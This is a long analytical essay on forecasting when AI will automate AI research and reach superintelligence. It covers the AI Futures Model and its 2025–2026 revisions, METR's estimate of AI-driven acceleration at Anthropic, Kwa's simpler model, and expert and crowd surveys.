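The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that takes as given how fast the leading company's computation and human workforce will grow. The model then calculates how much AI adds to the company's research, and runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

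The first stage ends with an Automated Coder. The forecaster extends the trend in time horizons to a length that seems sufficient for full coding automation, and converts that length into a requirement for effective compute. The model then moves the date later if growth in chips or staff slows, and earlier to account for AI's help with research. Each doubling of the time horizon might also be easier than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Replacing this assumption with a plain exponential trend, while keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs fixed, moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

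The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, guesses that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and so becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. This stage goes faster if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, if that taste improves quickly as effective compute grows, and if a shortage of computation for experiments doesn't cancel out the faster coding.

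In the third stage AI improves itself without needing human researchers, until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Makes all human AI researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
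| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | On nearly every cognitive task, surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass a median professional |

The group admits that the step from research ability to general ability, which the last two milestones need, is very rough.

Whether the third stage accelerates depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't. If better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take 30 months in the new model's median case and 11 months in the old one's. Still, doublings got faster in 38% of the new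 simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the old model. The full model's takeoff is also faster than this simplified case suggests, because computation grows too.

### A five-year delay from better modelling

With Lifland's median inputs, the new model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's. The gap is just over three years if the comparison is with the old model's exponential version, which gave September 2028. Most of the delay came from changes to the model and its assumptions, not from new evidence about AI.

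| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computation for experiments | 1 year |
| Other revised inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The largest change corrected the old model's mistaken assumption that if AI doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find. The old model also had a bug that overstated how much AI would help before the arrival of a superhuman coder.

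With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The middle 80% of his forecast ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He gave a 30% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three.

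Kokotajlo felt that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. But he mostly deferred to the model, and his median was late 2029. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, his shift had been closer to two years, from 2027 to 2029.

### Earlier dates in April and August

By April 2026 both forecasts had moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's newer set of tasks and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. The medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

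| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's | Brendan Halstead's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The three forecasters agreed more about early dates, and less about late ones, than their August medians in the table suggest. All three gave at least a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027. But Kokotajlo was 90% confident of one by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group had been inconsistent about this before, so part of the shift may reflect a clearer question.

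By then the forecasters had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement. Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

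months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central values were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. With these values, uplift minus 1 must double 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

The inputs are easier to interpret than a time horizon but still hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought progress was slower. A METR study found a much lower uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought that developers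 who expected AI to help had been less willing to take part. The table applies the formula to a range of these values, keeping U at 20.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | If uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | If it doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The third way to set the requirement used revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a guess about how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn implies a level of capability. A simpler calculation in the December post extrapolated the leading companies' revenue directly. Their revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

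Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. I give that agreement little weight because the same forecaster guessed the inputs for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

One August change, by contrast, made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model began simulating the training run needed to turn better software into a better AI.

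### How the scenario compared with events

The group could also forecast by measuring how far events had fallen behind the scenario and delaying the rest of it accordingly. They first estimated that events overall were moving at 65% of the predicted pace, though individual measures varied widely. Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

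Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the scenario's published graph, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research was well behind, largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

By August their grade was 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. A grade of 75% would put the arrival of an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up well. The next chapter, in which China's government brings its AI companies together and prioritises computing power, apparently had not. OpenAI and Anthropic had also not achieved the security against organised crime that OpenBrain has in the story.

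### METR's estimate of progress inside Anthropic

In November, new evidence came from inside Anthropic, where METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

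The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores had understated Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests.

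METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025, which is consistent with the earlier suggestion that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the explanation.

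Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. And the index mostly covers well-defined tasks with checkable answers.

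Lifland and colleagues translated the findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic agrees, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The same arithmetic with the 1.4-fold estimate would give a speed-up of only 1.3-fold.

Cotra explains that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress requires AI to make researchers much more than 1.7 times as productive. Capability depends on both training computation and algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. Measured growth in the early 2020s was 3.6-fold a year from computation and 3.0-fold from algorithms. At those rates, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments stays on trend, labour would have to become 2.5², or about six, times as productive.

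Cotra estimated four to nine times for a full doubling of progress, then raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find more quickly when progress is faster. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff had given a similar figure of 12.

### Filtering the simulations

The November evidence contradicted forecasts that were less than three months old. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by then. In February, AI's help with research had been one of the measures furthest behind *AI 2027*, but if METR was right, it was now five months ahead.

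Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up. This amounts to updating the probabilities of all the inputs at once, because it keeps only the combinations that produce that speed-up. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In a typical one, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

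Most of these simulations rose to 1.7 very suddenly. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the remaining simulations were growing more slowly and the date moved later.

Filtering can only keep histories that the model can generate. If the model left out something important, the histories that pass the filter may match November for the wrong reasons and go wrong afterwards. That is a good reason to look at simpler methods, which Lifland and colleagues also tried.

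| Method | Predicted arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered simulations, matching November only | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help with research rises faster with each index point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how many tasks it automates continues | late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of software feedback | some time in 2027 |
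| Staff's reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The straight-line method gives July or September, depending on whether its inputs are fixed, and doesn't assume that AI will speed up research any further. Davidson's model assumes that an explosion driven by software alone is possible. The last method relies on employees' estimates of their own productivity, which are probably too high, but its assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious.

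All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

They wrote the update quickly, warned that it might contain errors, and reached no strong conclusions about why the model had failed. They considered different inputs and changes to the model's structure, and the first leading candidate they list is the treatment of coding when AI is close to an Automated Coder.

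The December revision may help explain this. Its largest change lowered the estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated, which is the period the November evidence concerns. The correction for diminishing returns was surely right, but the revision may have lowered the estimate of AI's help too far. Lifland had also moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, whereas correcting this one would move it earlier.

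### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, so it can fail in many ways, and its users may struggle to find the cause. Thomas Kwa of METR built a smaller alternative in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* criticises the larger model as too sensitive to time horizons. Changing one parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

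Kwa's model drops time horizons and research taste and keeps two equations. In the notation used earlier, they are

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^λ × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f/(1 − f) = (CA/E)^v

Software quality A and the exponents λ and β are as before. L is human research labour, C is computation, ζ measures the gain from more computation, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which that share is one half. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the effect of their labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

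The exponent v determines how quickly automation increases as capability grows. Going from automating half of the tasks to automating 99% requires effective compute to rise by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the factor could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 240 million. At the growth rate assumed for early 2026, 13-fold a year, that increase would take between about 2.7 and 7.5 years.

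In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research in 2032. Kwa's assumptions were deliberately cautious: AI never automates everything, no task can replace another, and capability doesn't accelerate unless the inputs do. Research output still rose 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. The cautious assumptions make the result more persuasive than a similar date from a model that needs an intelligence explosion to produce it. But the model doesn't represent superhuman research taste separately, so it can't estimate how fast takeoff would be after 99% automation. Kwa also doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, since AI had automated very little before 2025.

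The November evidence also fits this model poorly, despite its simpler structure. Even with the most aggressive inputs, human research labour would have been only about six times as effective by November 2026. The exponent on labour is at most 0.35, so software would have improved less than twice as fast as it would have without AI. A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress seems to require software to improve about 2.5 times as fast. Either both models underestimated AI's contribution or the 1.7 figure is too high.

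### Is the 1.7 too high, and does it matter?

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that forecasters reacted too strongly. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt both the size of AI's contribution and its relevance to superintelligence.

METR studied how AI speeds up AI research. Its findings don't show whether an AI that excels at that research could soon match top experts at everything else. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI research will be automated, but think progress in other fields will be slower because it depends on data that takes time to collect. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. Lifland and colleagues partly allow for that possibility, since they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli calls that milestone superintelligence,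 though matching top experts is a lower bar than far surpassing them.

Tadepalli also finds the implied productivity gains implausible. The 12-fold figure came from polls in which Anthropic's staff reacted to a message with emojis. A sevenfold gain would be enough to explain a speed-up of about 1.6-fold, but consider what it would mean. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

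labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI makes labour seven times as productive, a company could lose 91% of its research computation and still progress as fast as it would with all of its computation and no AI. By a similar calculation, it would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up AI. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements.

OpenAI asked its own researchers such a question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. This implies that labour is only 1.3 times as productive as with GPT-5.2, enough to speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%. However, GPT-5.2 was already a useful research assistant, and the answers leave out the gain it provided. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be a little higher than 1.3.

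Google DeepMind's recovery is weaker evidence for the same view. Its public models were well behind in mid-2026 but competitive by November, even though its internal models were presumably worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, a company without it should have fallen further behind. But public releases don't show how far apart the internal models are.

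Tadepalli's strongest objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in the computation that researchers use to test ideas. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold, even if AI helped no more than before. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more computation. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that accounting for experimental computation brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

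Public spending figures don't show whether experiments grew faster than before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The increase could have paid for many more experiments, but the totals also include the cost of training models and serving customers. Spending also rose at a steady rate, about fourfold each year, which isn't evidence that experiments grew faster.

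If Tadepalli is right, the filtered simulations need the most revision, because they match a speed-up that AI supposedly caused and then let it compound. Extra computation can't compound in the same way, since the company has to keep buying it. The straight-line forecast of July or September 2027 would need less revision, because it assumes that the recent pace continues, whatever its cause, and a company could sustain that pace for another year by spending more.

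## Forecasts gathered from experts and crowds

Every model described so far depends on somebody's judgement about its inputs, and Lifland moved his forecast away from his own model's result partly because he didn't fully trust the model. Surveys instead ask people directly for a date. Respondents can allow for things that no equation includes, such as a war or a new law, but readers can't see how they reached their answers.

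### From three answers to a curve

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025, reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

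Half the respondents named the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. To each person's three points, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which has a scale parameter and a shape parameter.

Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 46. A gamma distribution with shape 2 has the formula

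P(arrival within t years) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ)

With θ at 11.9 years, the curve passes close to all three points. It also implies a 21% chance within ten years, a figure the respondent never gave. Because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, this method can't represent the view that machines may never do every task.

The last step is to average everyone's probabilities at each date, which is very different from averaging their dates. If two people each assume a constant hazard rate, one with a median of 5 years and the other with a median of 80, their medians average 42.5 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% after only 15 years, because the first person gives HLMI a nearly 90% chance of arriving by then. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

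The combined curve gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. It also gave a 10% chance by 2027, then four years away.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not when employers would adopt the machines.

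The gap also appeared in 2022 and in 2016, when the 352 researchers surveyed for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put full automation of labour 122 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made respondents think of obstacles. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

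The form of the question also affected the forecasts. For HLMI, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years had a median of 17 years, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities had a median of 34. The published 2047 therefore blends 2040 and 2057. Researchers also expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, even though they expected machines to surpass people at every task three years earlier.

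Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked, so a median from a single question could easily be wrong by decades. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative. Even the 34-year answer from 2023 was shorter than the combined 37-year answer from the year before, which Grace and colleagues take as evidence of a substantial shift towards earlier dates.

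### Newer panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

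The panel had to predict whether most of its members would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100. Multiplying the two answers gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. This is approximate because medians of separate questions don't combine exactly. Such a system might also exist for some years before the panel agrees that it does.

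Forecasters on Metaculus, a platform where anyone can post forecasts and build a track record, give much earlier dates. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, as of February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The definition requires a single system to pass a long Turing test against expert questioners, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most jobs, although assembling the model car requires robotic skills that the institute's definition leaves out.

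Who answers a survey can matter as much as the definition it uses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI, as Grace and colleagues define it, by 2030.

| Who answered | When | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
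| AI researchers | late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| Newsletter readers and others | around the start of 2025 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2030 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | Four-part test, including robotics | 2033 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
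| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | 2047, if before 2100 |

### Asking about superintelligence

These milestones all fall short of superintelligence, which surveys have covered much less often. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions once HLMI existed. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30 years, compared with 10% and 50% in the 2016 survey. Researchers now expected takeoff to start more than a decade earlier, but had hardly changed their views about how long it would last.

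Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion. They described an argument that technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years if AI did nearly all research. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought the argument had a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct.

Heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates for superintelligence. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

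Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 showed a similar divide. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting with coding and mathematics to developing AI on its own, but they disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, since they see unreleased systems, but they may also have joined those companies because they already expected rapid progress. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced coding and research systems to themselves, which would leave academics with even less evidence.

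### Who moved in November 2026

METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled led several well-known forecasters to revise their views within two weeks. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it.

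The interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had changed his own forecast three days earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. (He calls this superintelligence, though it is a lower bar than Christiano's.)

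Patel's case rested partly on METR's report but more on an analogy with mathematics, where AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. AI still shows little sign of inventing new mathematical concepts, but Patel thinks this limitation matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company only needs changes that make training work better, and trial and error can find many of them. The analogy is weaker when testing a change requires an enormous training run, because a computer can check a proof with little computation.

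Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He agreed with the direction of these revisions but thought many people should have made them months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how much faster their research was going. He also worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

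In a conversation with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. He thought there was too little evidence that AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and data.

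Erdil's range works out at about 3.5 to 7% a year, so Christiano's figure is roughly five to ten times as high. Even so, what happens in 2027 may do little to show which of them is closer. If someone now thinks yearly chances of 33% and 5% are equally plausible, a year without superintelligence or a deliberate slowdown should lower their confidence in the 33% figure only from 50% to 41%.

News reports can't easily convey such differences in probability. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported the new forecasts under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This claim would be equally true whether the chance were one in three or one in a hundred.

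### How independent are the forecasters?

Several people reached similar conclusions in one month, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because they drew on much of the same information. Patel relied partly on METR's report and thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the essay. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his forecast, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that Christiano's interview led him to shorten it further.

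A simple statistical formula shows how much this can matter. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n people is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question provide about as much information as ten independent forecasters. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is surely above zero because AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems. A larger survey estimates researchers' views more precisely but doesn't remove any mistake they share.

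### The record

The best-known study of past predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), examined 95 predicted dates for AI and concluded that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the finding that experts did no better came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless, though the experts did contradict one another.

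AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher surveys, suspects that published predictions are biased towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and to have their predictions published. Recent errors, however, have mostly been predictions that were too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged in 2023 that the 2016 survey had got the pace of progress "just right" across its 32 milestones. Since then, AI has advanced in mathematics faster than nearly all forecasters expected.

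| When | Who | Forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AI researchers | 50% by 2050 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | about 2054 |
| 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 60% by 2040, counting substantial help from AI |
| Summer 2026 | Leading human and AI forecasters | 5% by the end of 2026 |

AI solved one in September 2026. The December 2024 figure comes from Todd (2026), who compares many such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress most and that AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large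 effects on GDP or employment.

The institute's panel made a similar mistake about time horizons. In spring 2026, its experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Superforecasters may have done worse because, as a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes, they were chosen for skill at forecasting near-term political events, which might not carry over to a new technology years ahead. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems that make forecasts now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions but have also underestimated AI progress. Some experts he consulted don't think this shows a problem with forecasting. They have a point, because the questions are closely related, and one unexpectedly fast period of progress could make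 dozens of careful forecasts wrong together.

Accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-range forecast to trust either. The 421 people in Epoch AI's study predicted several results for the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
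| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted test scores about as well as those who expected it later. This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what the scores mean. Someone can predict next year's coding score exactly and still be wrong about whether an AI with that score can replace a programmer.

### What surveys can still contribute

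Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Asking panels about nearer events, such as time horizons and revenue, can start to fill that gap and show which assumptions produce the long-range disagreements. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, differ mainly on how far AI could improve itself without more chips. Evidence on that question would be more useful than many more opinions about the date.

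Grace and colleagues recommend using researchers' predictions alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters. That seems right, because researchers may notice obstacles that a model leaves out. People who know the technology well also disagree widely, giving dates from 2027 to the next century, so anyone whose model puts nearly all the probability within a few years needs a good explanation of what most of them have missed.

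## How the models differ and how to weigh them

The nine models and groups of models covered so far predict different events, and some don't predict a date. The table lists one representative forecast from each.

| Model | Milestone | Growth curve | Driver of growth | Main bottleneck | Central date when published | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-growth curves | World output reaches infinity in the model | Hyperbolic | Output pays for ideas, which raise output | Richer people have fewer children | 2047, from Roodman in 2020 | World growth staying near 3% a year |
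| Past failures | AI does virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as people | None, only a falling hazard rate | Accumulated research | Unknown difficulty | 8% chance by 2036, from Davidson in 2021 | AGI arriving within a few years |
| Training computation | One system as transformative as the Industrial Revolution | Exponential growth in effective compute | Spending, cheaper chips, better algorithms | Computation | 2052, from Cotra in 2020 | Effective compute passing the anchors without such a system |
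| Capability trends | Tasks of a chosen length | Exponential or slightly faster | Whatever drove past progress | Work that is hard to check | Month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028, on early 2026 data | Longer doubling times, or long horizons with little use at work |
| Software feedback | Progress ten times as fast | Hyperbolic if r is above 1 | AI research on software | Computation for experiments | No date, but 17 months after full automation | AI doing most research without a faster pace |
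| Improvement rounds | Unlimited growth by a finite date | Singular only if rounds shrink fast enough | Each AI helps build the next | Shortest possible round | None | Rounds that keep shrinking without reaching a minimum |
| Whole economy | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Faster than exponential during automation | Output reinvested in chips and research | Tasks that only people can do | 2043, from Davidson in 2023 | AI doing half of all tasks while growth stays ordinary |
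| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | Slows or accelerates, depending on the inputs | AI coding and research taste | Experiments and harder ideas | Late 2030, with Lifland's inputs in 2025 | AI's effect on research falling far outside the simulated range |
| Expert and crowd forecasts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | None stated | Respondents' own reasoning | Mistakes that respondents share | 2047, from researchers in 2023 | Milestones arriving decades early |

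Two rows list 2047 by coincidence. Roodman's date is the year an equation reaches infinity, and the researchers' date is the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task. Combining two rows requires first converting them to the same milestone, and that conversion, for example from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, is itself a forecast.

### Early or late, gradual or sudden

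Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three camps. "Scaling maximalists" expect today's methods, with more computation and modest improvements, to produce AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning needs something more. Some expect targeted improvements to be enough and put AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s, while others expect a radical break and put it in the 2050s or later. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, for example, has argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

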